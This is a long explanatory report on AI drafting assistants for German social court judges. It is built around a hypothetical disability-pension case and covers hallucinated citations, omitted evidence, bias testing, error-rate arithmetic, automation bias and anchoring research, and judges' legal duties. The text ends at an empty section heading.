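> The court cannot establish that the claimant's capacity had fallen below six hours a day by the end of March 2024. The court's expert was certain of a reduced capacity only from May 2025 (page 1,131). In June 2023 the insurer's doctor still found a capacity of six hours or more (page 212). The clinic's assessment (page 656) reflects her condition during inpatient treatment and does not prove a lasting reduction. The claimant bears the consequences of this uncertainty.

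The first paragraph grants Ms Keller's claim and the second dismisses it, though both cite the correct pages and sound like a court. The important difference is in the sentence about the clinic. In the first version, the judge decided that five weeks of observation were convincing. In the second, the instruction never mentioned dismissing the claim, but the model generated a finding that the observation was not convincing because a finished paragraph on this question has to give an answer.

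If the judge repeated the open instruction, the next draft might favour Ms Keller. Language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, so drafts on a close question can reach opposite results. A judge who sees only one draft won't notice how close the question was.

In a less obvious case between these two, the judge could enter only "grant the pension" and let the model find the reasons. The model might then rely on the psychiatrist's one-page letter, which the judge had found unconvincing. The judge would have decided the outcome but left the assessment of the evidence to the model. To keep control of both, the judge has to include the main findings and the reasons for them in the instruction. That takes longer than one click, but much less time than writing the whole judgment.

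### Fixed rules for the arithmetic

Some parts of a decision have only one correct answer once the facts are clear. The presidents of Germany's higher regional courts (Oberlandesgerichte) argue that courts should use the simplest and most reliable method for each task, and that fixed rules often suit these parts better than machine learning. German courts already use rule-based programs to calculate maintenance payments, legal aid and deadlines. In Schleswig-Holstein, software called Logos works out how the parties must share the costs and produces the wording for the operative part.

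In a hybrid drafting assistant, the judge would enter or confirm the facts, a program with fixed rules would calculate the result, and a language model would write the explanation. The software could then compare every number in the draft with the calculated values and reject the text if one differs. Current language models are good at arithmetic, but fixed rules give the same result every time, and a party to the case can follow each step.

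OLGA shows how the calculating half works. In June 2023 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that diesel buyers could receive between 5 and 15 percent of the purchase price, even if the manufacturer had not acted intentionally. The court must also consider what the buyer has gained from driving the car and what the car is still worth. If these two amounts together exceed the purchase price, no damage remains. For example, if a car cost 30,000 euros, its use was worth 18,000 euros and it would still sell for 13,000, the buyer has received 31,000 euros in value and gets no compensation.

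Spoenle explains that the project team set out to automate this by connecting OLGA to a commercial database of car values. The judges provided the formulas. In 2024 each panel tested the procedure on up to 100 older appeals. The panels asked the parties for missing data, such as the current mileage, and OLGA was to analyse the answers. The court then gradually extended the procedure to all pending appeals. If damage remains, OLGA can calculate the amount, and the court can suggest a settlement before it schedules a hearing. If no damage remains, OLGA identifies the case and helps fill in the standard decision. The text comes from the judges' templates, so OLGA does not yet have the generative component of a hybrid system.

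In a social court, a program using fixed rules could calculate basic income support from the standard benefit, the rent and the claimant's income after allowances. It could also check Ms Keller's contributions. Assuming she worked without a break until March 2022, she has 39 months of contributions in the five years before January 2024, three more than she needs. If the program counts back from May 2025 instead, it finds only 23.

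Both counts are correct, but they lead to opposite results. The program needs the date on which her capacity fell, and finding that date is the difficult part of the case. If the judge enters January 2024, the judge has decided the outcome and the program only checks a condition. If the software takes the date from the expert's report because that is the latest medical document, the software has decided the outcome, and the draft would present a disputed finding as a simple matter of counting months. A hybrid for social courts should therefore mark each input as either undisputed or the judge's own finding, and stop if the judge has not yet made a finding on a disputed input.

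### What exists for social courts

In April 2025 Baden-Württemberg's justice ministry gave Karrais and Weinmann two reasons for not pursuing systems that propose decisions: the final decision must remain with a human, and judges spend considerably more time working out the facts and the dispute from the file than reaching the decision. If social court judges divide their time in the same way, a file-review assistant such as StruKI would save them more time than a drafting assistant, with less risk that the software chooses the outcome.

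The ministry was watching MAKI, a project for mass cases led by Lower Saxony, and intended to decide later whether to use it in its own courts. It expected MAKI to be able to propose specific decisions based on earlier rulings by the same panel. A year later, the register described MAKI more modestly, as a tool that structures, summarises and compares the contents of files to support decisions. The regional courts in Hildesheim and Osnabrück were testing it, and Baden-Württemberg planned to join a test in air-passenger cases.

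If MAKI proposes decisions, it would choose the outcome in its draft, guided by the panel's own past rulings. This makes sense when the panel has already decided the same legal question many times. It would help much less in Ms Keller's case, because no earlier ruling can show whether she was able to work six hours a day in January 2024.

MAKI, FraUKe, OLGA and the Erding pilot all belong to the ordinary courts, which hear civil and criminal cases. The register concentrates on those courts, so it cannot show whether any German social court has since started to test a drafting tool. Germany's caution also reveals little about other countries. Spain's labour and social courts (juzgados de lo social) and Brazil's federal courts, which hear a great many social insurance cases, work under different rules and may have gone further.

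## What goes wrong in drafts and how drafting systems are tested

A judge can find some mistakes in a draft decision within seconds. Others are not visible in the text itself, and only someone who knows the whole file or compares many drafts can notice them.

### Mistakes that a lookup can find

Invented citations are the easiest errors to find because a search for the case number returns nothing, but some courts have still issued rulings that contain them. The presidents of the higher regional courts (Oberlandesgerichte) attribute such hallucinations to the way language models generate probable sequences of words, and to training that generalises knowledge so heavily that some answers are wrong. Case numbers are especially prone to this error. Those of the Federal Social Court follow a fixed pattern of panel, area of law, running number and year, so a model can easily generate one that looks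 right but belongs to no judgment.

Restricting the model to a closed collection of sources largely solves this problem if the software enforces the restriction. The model inserts only the internal label of a retrieved judgment, and an ordinary program replaces the label with the court, date and case number from the database. If the model writes out a case number, the program looks it up and blocks the draft when there is no match. Instructing the model to cite real judgments is a much weaker safeguard.

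Repeating a calculation exposes wrong arithmetic, but current models seldom make arithmetic errors. They are more likely to start from a wrong figure, for instance by counting a month of contributions twice because the claimant had two jobs at the time. A fixed-rule calculation prevents this if it works from the insurance record.

Superseded law is harder to spot because the outdated text was once correct. The standard benefit for a single adult was 502 euros a month in 2023 and rose to 563 euros in January 2024. A draft about 2023 that uses the later rate is wrong by 61 euros a month. The court needs the rate that applied in the disputed months, and that may not be the newest rate or the one that appears most often in the model's training text. Searching by meaning doesn't help, because two versions of the same section have almost identical vectors. The collection therefore has to store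 each version of a statute with the dates it took effect and expired, and the software has to filter by date before it searches.

### Real citations that do not support the claim

A draft may also cite a real judgment for a rule that the judgment does not contain. This mistake is easy to make with German judgments because they set out both sides' arguments before the court's reasons. A search may find a passage that describes a claimant's argument on the point at issue, and the model may present that argument as the court's view even though the court rejected it later in the judgment.

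In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) measured mistakes of this kind in commercial legal research tools that use retrieval-augmented generation. They put about 200 questions on US law to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of the questions, compared with 43 percent for GPT-4 without a legal database. The tests date from 2024, so the percentages are for products with much older models. The study's definition of hallucination is still worth copying, because the tools would have scored far better on a test that only checked whether each judgment exists.

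Source links help if they open the exact passage and show whether it comes from the parties' arguments or the court's reasons. A second system can also compare each sentence of the draft with the cited passage and flag those that don't match. It should use a different model, since a copy of the first may well repeat its errors. Even a good checker won't detect omissions, because it checks only what the draft contains.

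### Mistakes that require knowledge of the file

A draft can omit even a medical report that the overview of the file listed. For example, if the search passes only the twenty best matches to the model and the clinic's report on Ms Keller ranks twenty-first, the model never receives that report.

A simple count can catch this omission. If the file contains four assessments of her working hours and the draft mentions three, a program can identify the fourth and require the judge to add it or mark it as irrelevant. This check depends on a complete and accurate list of the documents in the file.

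One-sided weighing is harder to notice because all the reports appear in the draft. The draft might discount the psychiatrist's letter for its lack of test results without mentioning that the insurer's doctor examined Ms Keller only once. One cause is that a finished paragraph has to reach a conclusion. Herrmann (2026) describes a related weakness in AI models, which can produce plausible legal text without following the sequence of steps that a legal test requires. Part of the evidence dates from 2023, and models have improved a great deal since then. Better models may follow the steps more reliably, but weighing two doctors' conflicting opinions has no fixed answer.

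The software can show the problem by drafting the paragraph twice from the same evidence, once for the claimant and once against. It can also shuffle the order of the reports and generate the paragraph twenty times. If twelve drafts grant the pension and eight dismiss the claim, the judge learns that the question is close, although the split doesn't show who should win. Asking the model why it preferred one report is less useful. The presidents of the higher regional courts regard such explanations as plausible reconstructions that don't directly show the model's internal process.

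### Different treatment of groups

Unequal treatment may not be visible in any single draft. Models learn from texts that reflect the habits of past doctors and judges, so a model could describe a man's pain as a finding and a woman's as a complaint, or treat a claimant who needs an interpreter as less credible. The presidents' paper warns that people may recognise such prejudices only in retrospect, or never.

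Developers can test whether a characteristic affects the drafts by copying a set of files and changing only that characteristic. Suppose they copy 200 files and change only the claimant's name and sex. The drafts reach different outcomes in 12 pairs, and in 10 of these the woman does worse. If sex made no difference, the woman would be equally likely to do better or worse in each of the 12 pairs, and a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 4 percent of the time. This result is a good reason to investigate, but it isn't proof. The developers should also run unchanged files twice, because some outcomes will differ by chance alone.

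The test should compare wording as well as outcomes, and the readers who compare the wording should not know which version they have. Removing names before the model writes is a partial safeguard, because an interpreter's invoice or a work history can reveal the same information. That information is also sometimes legally relevant. For example, a court cannot decide a foreign national's claim to benefits without knowing the person's nationality and residence status.

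### Precision and recall

Two measures describe how well software extracts facts from a file:

precision = correct extracted facts / all extracted facts

recall = correct extracted facts / all relevant facts in the file

Suppose a file contains 50 relevant facts. The software extracts 48, of which 45 are correct. Its precision is 45/48, or 94 percent, and its recall is 45/50, or 90 percent. The judge's list therefore has three wrong entries, and five relevant facts are missing or distorted.

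Both numbers matter, but recall matters more in a social court. A judge can open the source link of a wrong entry and correct it, but a missing fact leaves no entry to check. In a civil case where both sides have lawyers, the side that benefits from the fact will usually point it out. An unrepresented claimant may not know that the fact is important, and the duty to investigate obliges the court to find it anyway.

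With anonymisation software, too, missing a name is worse than blacking out a word needlessly, because a missed name can expose a person and an unnecessary redaction is mostly a nuisance. FAU Erlangen-Nürnberg's *Sachbericht zum Verwendungsnachweis „Automatische Anonymisierung von Gerichtsentscheidungen für E-Justice und Legal-Tech (AnGer)“* gives priority to high recall, especially for names and addresses, because the law requires courts to anonymise judgments correctly before publishing them.

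Software with 90 percent recall can miss a necessary fact in more than 10 percent of cases. If a case depends on three facts and the software has an independent 10 percent chance of missing each one, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent. In practice, misses tend to cluster, because software that overlooks a report misses all the facts in it. Fewer files would then have gaps, but the gaps would be larger. Average recall also gives the date of a cover letter the same weight as a clinic's finding, so a court should measure recall separately for the facts that can decide a case.

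Developers often combine the two measures into a single number, the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score in the example is about 92 percent. A tool with the two values reversed, 90 percent precision and 94 percent recall, would have the same score but serve a social court better. A court that buys software should therefore ask for both values. It should accept somewhat lower precision in return for higher recall, as long as the list stays short enough for judges to keep reading it.

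Recall also takes more work to measure than precision. A tester can find the precision by checking 48 entries against their links, but to find the recall, someone has to read the whole file and decide what is relevant before seeing the software's list. Two judges may well disagree on whether a file contains 50 relevant items or 60, so at least two should do this independently and settle the differences. Synthetic files avoid much of this work because the people who write them know what they put in, but they are usually tidier than a real insurer's file.

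### Why one successful test is not enough

Large language models are harder to test than ordinary court software. A program that calculates legal aid correctly for a certain income will do so every time. The presidents' paper explains that a large language model's success in one case doesn't guarantee the desired behaviour in another. Its drafts are also harder to judge than a calculation, because several different paragraphs on the same medical evidence may be legally defensible.

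The paper recommends that courts choose purposes they can test, starting with narrow tasks that prepare the judge's decision without influencing its content, such as extracting the date and author of each document. It also considers legal research outside the file easier to assess. Drafting the reasons is well outside this range of tasks. A court that wants a drafting assistant can test many parts of the draft separately, including whether each citation exists and supports its sentence, whether the numbers match, and whether every medical report appears. To assess how well the evidence is weighed, the court would still need experienced judges to rate drafts without knowing who or what wrote them.

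Such tests need more cases than a short pilot usually provides. If software makes no serious mistake in 100 representative files, its true error rate could still be about 3 percent. To rule out a rate above 1 percent with the usual 95 percent confidence, the court would need around 300 files without a serious mistake. It would also have to repeat at least part of the test after an update because, as the presidents note, small changes in a model can have large effects.

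No error rates are available for StruKI or calliora's assistant, so the nearest substitute in Germany is research on similar tasks. In *Summarisation of German Judgments in conjunction with a Class-based Evaluation*, Steffes, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to summarise German judgments and rated the results separately for language, pertinence, completeness and correctness. They concluded that the summaries were not yet good enough for practical use, though this may no longer be true of models in late 2026. The separate ratings are likely to stay useful for longer, because a summary can be well written and correct but omit the point that matters. Summarising a finished judgment is easier than drafting one because a court has already sorted the facts.

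Judging by its title, the JUDGE-KI project is closer to everyday legal work. HTW Berlin, a university of applied sciences, and the company Axotek worked on legal support through generative AI from June 2024 to November 2025, with funding from the federal research ministry. Their final report, *Juristische Unterstützung durch Generative Künstliche Intelligenz* by Heckelmann, Filippova and Dannemann-Freitag (2026), is a 25-page account, written for the ministry, of how they used the grant. A court should not treat such a report as an acceptance test for its own files without first knowing how many cases the developers used, whether these were real, and who decided what counted as a correct answer.

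### What general tests of guessing measure

Tests of general-purpose models measure something different. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and calculates the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. It publishes this share as the model's "hallucination rate".

This guessing rate differs from the share of all answers that were wrong, so a model with a much higher rate can still make fewer mistakes. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on half of the remaining 20, giving 10 wrong answers. Another answers 40 correctly and guesses on a fifth of the remaining 60, giving 12 wrong answers.

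The test also measures how well a model recalls facts from memory, while a court tool receives the file and a collection of law. Such a tool may answer correctly about something the model never learned, or misread a page it was given. It may also leave out a report, an error that a test of single questions doesn't measure.

Such a rate is still useful for choosing a model, because case files have gaps too. Ms Keller's spinal scan has no date, and a model that tends to guess might supply one. A court can test for this by including questions that the file does not answer and counting how often the software reports that the answer is missing.

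### A US program that checks disability decisions

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) uses a program called Insight to check draft decisions on disability benefits for about 30 possible quality problems. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. About 1,500 administrative law judges hold hearings for the agency. A judge typically gives instructions to a decision writer, who drafts the decision and returns it for review. Insight can check the draft before the judge issues the decision. On appeal, staff also use Insight to look for problems in decisions already issued.

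Insight first extracts the findings and reasons from the text. It then retrieves data about the claimant from the agency's case systems and applies fixed rules and machine learning to both. For example, if a decision cites a US disability rule that depends on the claimant's age, Insight can check the stored date of birth and warn the user when the rule does not apply. It does not decide any part of the case or recommend how to fix the problem.

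Appeals staff received the full version of the software in late 2017, and hearing offices received it in late 2018. In an earlier trial with volunteers, the software did not slow case processing, and a large majority of those surveyed found its feedback accurate and easy to interpret. These results are encouraging, but the volunteers may already have been more careful than their colleagues. Glaze and colleagues report that later internal studies linked the software's use to better work and more efficient processing. They describe formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy as limited.

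SSA decisions follow a fixed sequence of five questions, from whether the claimant is working to whether other suitable jobs exist. The agency's templates put the findings in that order, which made them much easier for Insight to find. German social court judgments are less uniform, but large language models now handle free text far better than the simpler methods many of Insight's checks used.

Insight would probably not have found the missing report in Ms Keller's case, because it compares the decision with structured data such as the date of birth. Glaze and colleagues acknowledge that tools of this kind can match people's performance only if they have the same information. A version for social courts would also have to read the medical file.

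The same appeals office also built a model that estimated how likely each pending case was to end in an award of benefits. Staff used it to move promising cases forward in the queue, and the agency withheld the estimates from the people deciding the cases to avoid influencing them. The model marked about 10 percent of cases as likely awards, but only 2.5 to 3 percent usually ended in a fully favourable decision, so its precision could hardly have exceeded 30 percent. That was tolerable for ordering a queue, where a false alarm only meant that someone read a case earlier than necessary, but the same precision would make software for drafting decisions useless.

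In its AI inventory, SSA (2024) described Insight as software used at both hearings and appeals. It is unclear whether the agency still uses it in 2026, or whether a large language model now does some of Insight's checks.

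## How a ready-made draft affects the judge who reads it

A judge who signs a draft has to catch any mistakes the software made. How well judges can do this depends on how people read a finished text, which psychologists have studied for decades, though mostly outside courts.

If the system gives the judge in Ms Keller's case the draft that dismisses her claim, the judge may follow it even after reading the clinic's report, which supports her. If the software does not show the judge that report, the judge may not notice the gap, because the draft looks complete and there seems to be no reason to go back to the file. The Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte describe both mistakes as forms of automation bias, the tendency to give a system's output too much weight and to stop checking for oneself. They draw on a 2026 review by Romeo and Conti, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI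 collaboration*.

A judge who distrusts the software can still be influenced by anchoring, the tendency of a first number, text or proposal to influence a later judgment. The draft on Ms Keller opens with the court's expert, who was certain of a reduced capacity only from May 2025. A judge who rejects the draft's conclusion may still keep its structure and ask whether the clinic's report is strong enough to overcome the expert's doubts. Without the draft, the same judge might have started with the five weeks in the clinic and asked whether the expert had said anything against them. The presidents describe a closely related "default effect", in which people tend to keep what is already there even when changing it would take little work.

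Warning judges that the software makes mistakes may stop some of them from following it blindly. But a warning does not restore a missing report, and it may do little to reduce anchoring, which affects sceptics too.

### Many similar cases and little time

According to the presidents, automation bias becomes more likely where people routinely make large numbers of similar decisions. After fifty correct drafts on the same rent limit, checking the fifty-first seems pointless. Rare errors may also be harder to spot. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in images that resembled baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Reading a judgment is a different task, but if the same thing happens there, judges will catch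 a smaller share of the errors as the software improves and errors become rarer.

Correcting a draft is harder under time pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when correction took extra effort, and those who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer. A social court judge can accept a draft by signing it but may have to write several pages to reject it. This difference matters most in interim proceedings, where judges have the least time.

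### A chatbot for 1,559 judges

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) describes the largest experiment with an AI assistant for judges, in which 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan were randomly assigned to three groups. The first group of 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and a course on using it in court. JudgeGPT is a chatbot that searches Pakistani judgments and statutes and can draft text from them. Another 180 judges received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and the remaining 182 took only the general course.

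The researchers then read the chat logs. In nearly 60 percent of the requests, judges wanted information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already decided the result and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, the judge asked the chatbot to assess what the right decision was, supply the reasoning or write an order with little input. These last requests resemble the open instruction in Ms Keller's case, which leaves the outcome to the software. So some judges do hand over that decision when they can, even though the experiment included training and a warning to verify the answers.

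Courts with more trained users resolved more cases. A court where about 20 percent of the judges had the chatbot and had taken the specific course resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year than it would have with no such judges, an increase of 6.3 percent over the average. If this estimate is taken literally, each of these judges resolved roughly 30 percent more cases. That is a large increase for a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, and the figures cover only one year after the introduction.

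The quality of rulings did not visibly decline. Appeals per resolved case fell slightly, by less than 1 percent, although this result did not hold under the strictest statistical checks. A language model also compared rulings that the same judge had written before and after the experiment began, without being told which was which. It rated the later ruling higher in about 59 percent of pairs from trained judges who had the chatbot, and in 42 percent of pairs from the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample agreed with the model's ratings about as often as they agreed with each other.

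These results are encouraging, but Mehmood and colleagues report no test of whether judges noticed errors in drafts. Appeals are a poor substitute for such a test. Ms Keller will not appeal over a clinic report if she doesn't know that the software hid it, and Pakistan's higher courts will need years to review enough of these cases to show how often the judges were wrong. Comparing how clearly two rulings present the facts also cannot reveal a fact missing from both.

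### Judges who ignore the algorithm

Most other research on judges concerns risk scores. US criminal courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed this research and found that the scores had at most a modest effect on decisions, that judges often overrode them, and that there was little sign of judges relying on them too much.

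In a randomised field trial with a sample of 1,891, judges who received a score followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time. This doesn't show how much the score influenced them, because they might have made many of the same decisions without it. The score made no significant difference to how often they misjudged who would reoffend.

Laboratory studies have found similar results. In one, participants changed their prediction in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, advice made participants' predictions more accurate, but still clearly less accurate than the algorithm's, so participants must have ignored some good advice.

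Field data from Virginia show a larger effect. Researchers examined more than 50,000 convictions in which judges received a score and, for low-risk offenders, a recommendation of an alternative to jail such as probation. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports that the recommendation raised the chance of avoiding jail by 16 percent for drug crimes, 11 percent for fraud and 6 percent for larceny. Another Virginia study, covered in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review, found that such recommendations influenced judges less over time.

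Judges are sometimes right to override a score. A study of 62 judges found that some made better decisions than the algorithm. These judges seemed to make good use of details the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address is a weak predictor of what a person will do.

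Officials outside the courts also seem to defer to algorithms less than the term "automation bias" suggests. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and they did not follow the algorithm more readily. The civil servants took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, so they may have been unusually wary.

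These findings are good reason not to assume that judges will approve whatever a computer proposes. But they concern a number or a short recommendation, and a draft probably affects judges differently. A judge can simply ignore a risk score, but has to replace a draft's reasons to depart from it, and the draft contains only a selection of the facts. In the data-labelling experiment, people left errors in place because correcting them took effort. The modest effect of scores is therefore weak evidence that drafts are harmless.

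Human proposals can also strongly influence a judge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study of bail decisions in which judges said they considered many factors but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. A social court judge likewise starts with a file in which the authority has already explained why it refused the claim. Because judges already work with such anchors, a fair test of a drafting assistant would compare it with how they work now.

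### Anchors that should not have mattered

*Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) reports the best-known anchoring experiments with German legal professionals. In one of them, participants read about a fictional shoplifter and rolled a pair of dice to determine how many months the prosecutor would demand. The researchers had loaded the dice to always total either three or nine. Participants who rolled nine gave the shoplifter about eight months on average, and those who rolled three gave her about five. They had rolled the dice themselves, so they knew the number had nothing to do with the case.

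An American experiment more closely resembles the situation of a judge who rejects a proposal. Thomson Reuters' *invisible judgments* mentions the study, in which researchers from Cornell and Vanderbilt tested 167 federal magistrate judges. In the anchoring task, judges had to set damages for a badly injured man. Some first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case, based on the plainly false claim that it was worth less than $75,000. These judges awarded $882,000 on average, while the others awarded $1,249,000.

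Both experiments used short fictional cases and asked for a number on an open scale. Ms Keller's working capacity falls into one of three categories, which leaves less room for a gradual shift. A degree of disability is a number, so it is more like a sentence or an award of damages. If a draft proposes 40 and the medical evidence would support either 40 or 50, a small pull towards the draft keeps the claimant below the threshold for severe disability. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

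### No results from Göttingen, and none from social courts

Universität Göttingen's *Künstliche Intelligenz unterstützt Richterinnen und Richter in Zivilprozessen* (June 2023) announced a study to accompany the trial of an AI assistant in the courts of Lower Saxony, Germany. The state's justice ministry provided 72,000 euros over two years. Philipp Reuß, a law professor, and Valentin Gold, a social scientist, were to examine the legal and technical limits of such a system in civil cases, including what it would take for judges and the public to accept it.

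Searches have found no published results from the study the university announced. The third volume of the *Göttinger Kolloquien zur Digitalisierung des Zivilverfahrensrechts* (2024) includes a colloquium on AI and judicial decision-making, but it took place in the winter of 2022/23, before the announcement. The announcement does not mention an experiment on whether judges overlook errors. Of the studies described here, only the Pakistani one gave judges a tool that writes drafts, and none involved a social court.

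### How many errors get through

Without such a study, a court can only estimate how many errors would remain in signed rulings. Suppose a draft contains 40 statements that could be wrong, and each is wrong with a probability of 1 percent, independently of the others. The chance of at least one error in the draft is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

If the judge catches 80 percent of the errors, each statement is still wrong in the signed ruling with a probability of 0.2 percent, and about 7.7 percent of rulings contain an error. All of these inputs are assumptions. The last row of the table shows better software read by a less attentive judge:

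| Chance that a statement is wrong | Errors the judge catches | Rulings with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 33% |
| 1% | 50% | 18% |
| 1% | 80% | 7.7% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 9.5% |

Halving the software's error rate leaves more faulty rulings than before if the judge then catches only 50 percent of the errors instead of 80 percent. It is unknown whether detection would fall that far, but a court that buys a better model should not assume that faulty rulings will fall in proportion.

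In practice, errors are not independent, because one overlooked report can make several statements wrong. If errors always came in groups of four and the average number per draft stayed the same, only 10 percent of drafts would contain any. Errors can also spread across cases. An outdated rent limit in a shared text block would appear in every ruling that uses the block, and a judge who overlooks the error once will probably overlook it again.

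The judge's detection rate is an average too. If eight of ten errors are invented case numbers and the other two misrepresent a medical report, a judge who catches only the eight has a detection rate of 80 percent but misses the two most likely to change the outcome. The calculation also leaves out omissions, because a missing report is not among the 40 statements. On the other hand, many errors, such as a wrong date for a routine letter, don't affect the outcome.

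Public opinion may not put much pressure on courts to check drafts carefully. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to rate decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants considered decisions by an algorithm alone less fair than those by a human. Even minimal human review of the algorithm's recommendation closed this gap, though only partly among Black liberals. Many people seem to be reassured by the presence of a judge and to pay little attention to how much the judge does.

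### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The most obvious remedy is for the judge to form a view before opening the draft. According to Minnesota Lawyer (2026), Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, sometimes has AI draft a ruling in an area of law he knows well, after he has decided the case. His practice shows that this is feasible, but not that it prevents mistakes.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) provides some experimental support. It tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI system's advice, for example by giving their own answer first. The 199 participants had to choose healthier ingredients for meals. They relied less on wrong advice with these designs than when they were just shown the advice and an explanation. They also liked these designs less, which is a practical problem if judges can choose how to use the software. A judge's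 first view can also become an anchor. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, among the weaknesses that experiments have found in legal decision-makers. Deciding first would not help Ms Keller if the judge formed that view from an overview that left out the clinic's report.

A confidence label helps a judge only if the system is less certain when it is wrong. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested language models on Indian law and found that they did well on established contract principles but poorly on recent changes to statutes. The rate of high-confidence errors peaked at 31.7 percent. In those cases, a confidence label would have made the wrong answer more persuasive. Social law changes often, so a court would have to check the labels against its own cases before showing them to judges. Comparing several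 drafts of the same paragraph may be more informative, but it would not expose an error that all of them share.

A court could also plant known errors in drafts to keep judges alert and measure how many they catch, much as airport security inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans. For legal drafts, the nearest evidence is a survey of 380 Indian law students in the same paper. Students who had come across invented citations said they checked more often. Bad experiences may have made them more careful, but the finding relies on their own accounts, and careful students may find more invented citations. Planted errors would be risky in real cases, since one could end up in a signed ruling. Practice files avoid that risk, though judges may be more careful when they know they are being tested.

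Of the ways to reduce anchoring, asking for counter-arguments has the most direct evidence behind it. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer asked German car experts to value a used car after someone had suggested a price that was much too high or too low. The suggestion had less influence on experts who first had to name reasons why it might be wrong. A drafting assistant could likewise list the best arguments against its own result. In Ms Keller's case, the strongest argument against dismissing her claim is on page 656 of the file, and the software can list it only if it received that page.

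## What the judge must decide and check personally

A judge who decides a case before opening the AI's draft is probably less anchored by it. German law may require part of this practice. No German statute sets out how social court judges should use a drafting assistant, so their duties follow from rules that long predate the software.

### Existing duties and a ready-made draft

Article 92 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, entrusts judicial power to "the judges". A working group of judges and court staff wrote the court presidents' April 2026 paper (Arbeitsgruppe „Einsatz von KI und algorithmischen Systemen in der Justiz“, 2026), which concludes that a human being must make the decision directly and take responsibility for it. Software may help with the preparation, but a judge who signs a draft without reading it has made the decision only formally.

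Article 101 guarantees everyone their lawful judge. A court's allocation plan must determine in advance who hears which case, so that nobody can pick a judge to get a particular result. If a drafting assistant chose the outcomes and judges merely signed them, the plan would still name a judge, but the outcome would depend on whoever configured the software.

Article 97 makes judges independent and subject only to the law. It mainly protects them from ministries and court administrators. The working group also warns of indirect influence, which occurs when judges adopt a system's suggestions so routinely that the suggestions become binding in practice. A judge may adopt a suggestion only after examining it and becoming convinced it is right. This matters especially in social courts, because the state would supply the software and the defendant is usually a public body.

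The Social Courts Act adds four duties. The duty to investigate has the most direct effect on the draft in Ms Keller's case. The draft dismisses her claim because it remains uncertain when her capacity fell. A court may decide on that basis only after making all reasonable inquiries. Here, the judge could still ask the clinic's doctors what they observed, or ask the court's expert to comment on January 2024. The software wrote a final answer from the six passages it had. A judge who signed it without considering further inquiries would probably breach the duty to investigate, even if every sentence in the draft were correct.

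The court must also hear the parties, which means it must take note of what they submit and base its judgment only on facts and evidence they could comment on. Suppose the draft adds that depression of Ms Keller's kind usually improves within a year. If no doctor's report in the file contains this claim, the judge must either delete it or tell the parties about it, explain its basis and let them respond.

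The court weighs the evidence freely, according to the conviction it has gained from the proceedings as a whole. No rule ranks a court-appointed expert above a clinic. The proceedings include the hearing, where Ms Keller may describe an ordinary day or contradict a report, and a draft written the week before cannot take account of what she says there.

Finally, the judgment must state the reasons that convinced the judges. A legally sound reason isn't enough if they did not act on it. If they followed the clinic because it had observed Ms Keller for five weeks, but the draft relies on her psychiatrist's letter, the judgment misstates why she won.

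### Lay judges and the finished text

If Ms Keller's case goes to a hearing, the two lay judges will often know little about it beyond the professional judge's account and what they hear in the courtroom. In the private deliberation afterwards, the professional judge presides and votes last. This old rule makes it harder for the lay judges to simply follow the most senior person. Bringing a finished judgment to the deliberation would undermine the rule, because the lay judges would know the presiding judge's apparent answer and reasons before giving their own.

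The Social Courts Act does not forbid judges to write an opinion before the hearing, and they did so long before AI existed. But a tool that produces a full judgment in a minute will make the practice more common. It is safest to generate the text only after the vote. This fits the normal procedure, in which the court announces its decision at the end of the hearing and the professional judge writes the reasons afterwards. A judge who wants a draft earlier should keep it from the lay judges until they have voted, or bring a draft for each possible outcome.

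The lay judges may outvote the professional judge, who then has to write reasons for a result he or she opposed. In that case, the instruction to the software must contain the majority's reasons, so the judge should note them before the lay judges leave.

In interim proceedings and for a Gerichtsbescheid, where a quick draft is most tempting, the professional judge decides alone and without a vote. Many judges work out the answer while they write, so there may be no clear moment when the decision is complete and the drafting begins.

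### The court presidents' red line

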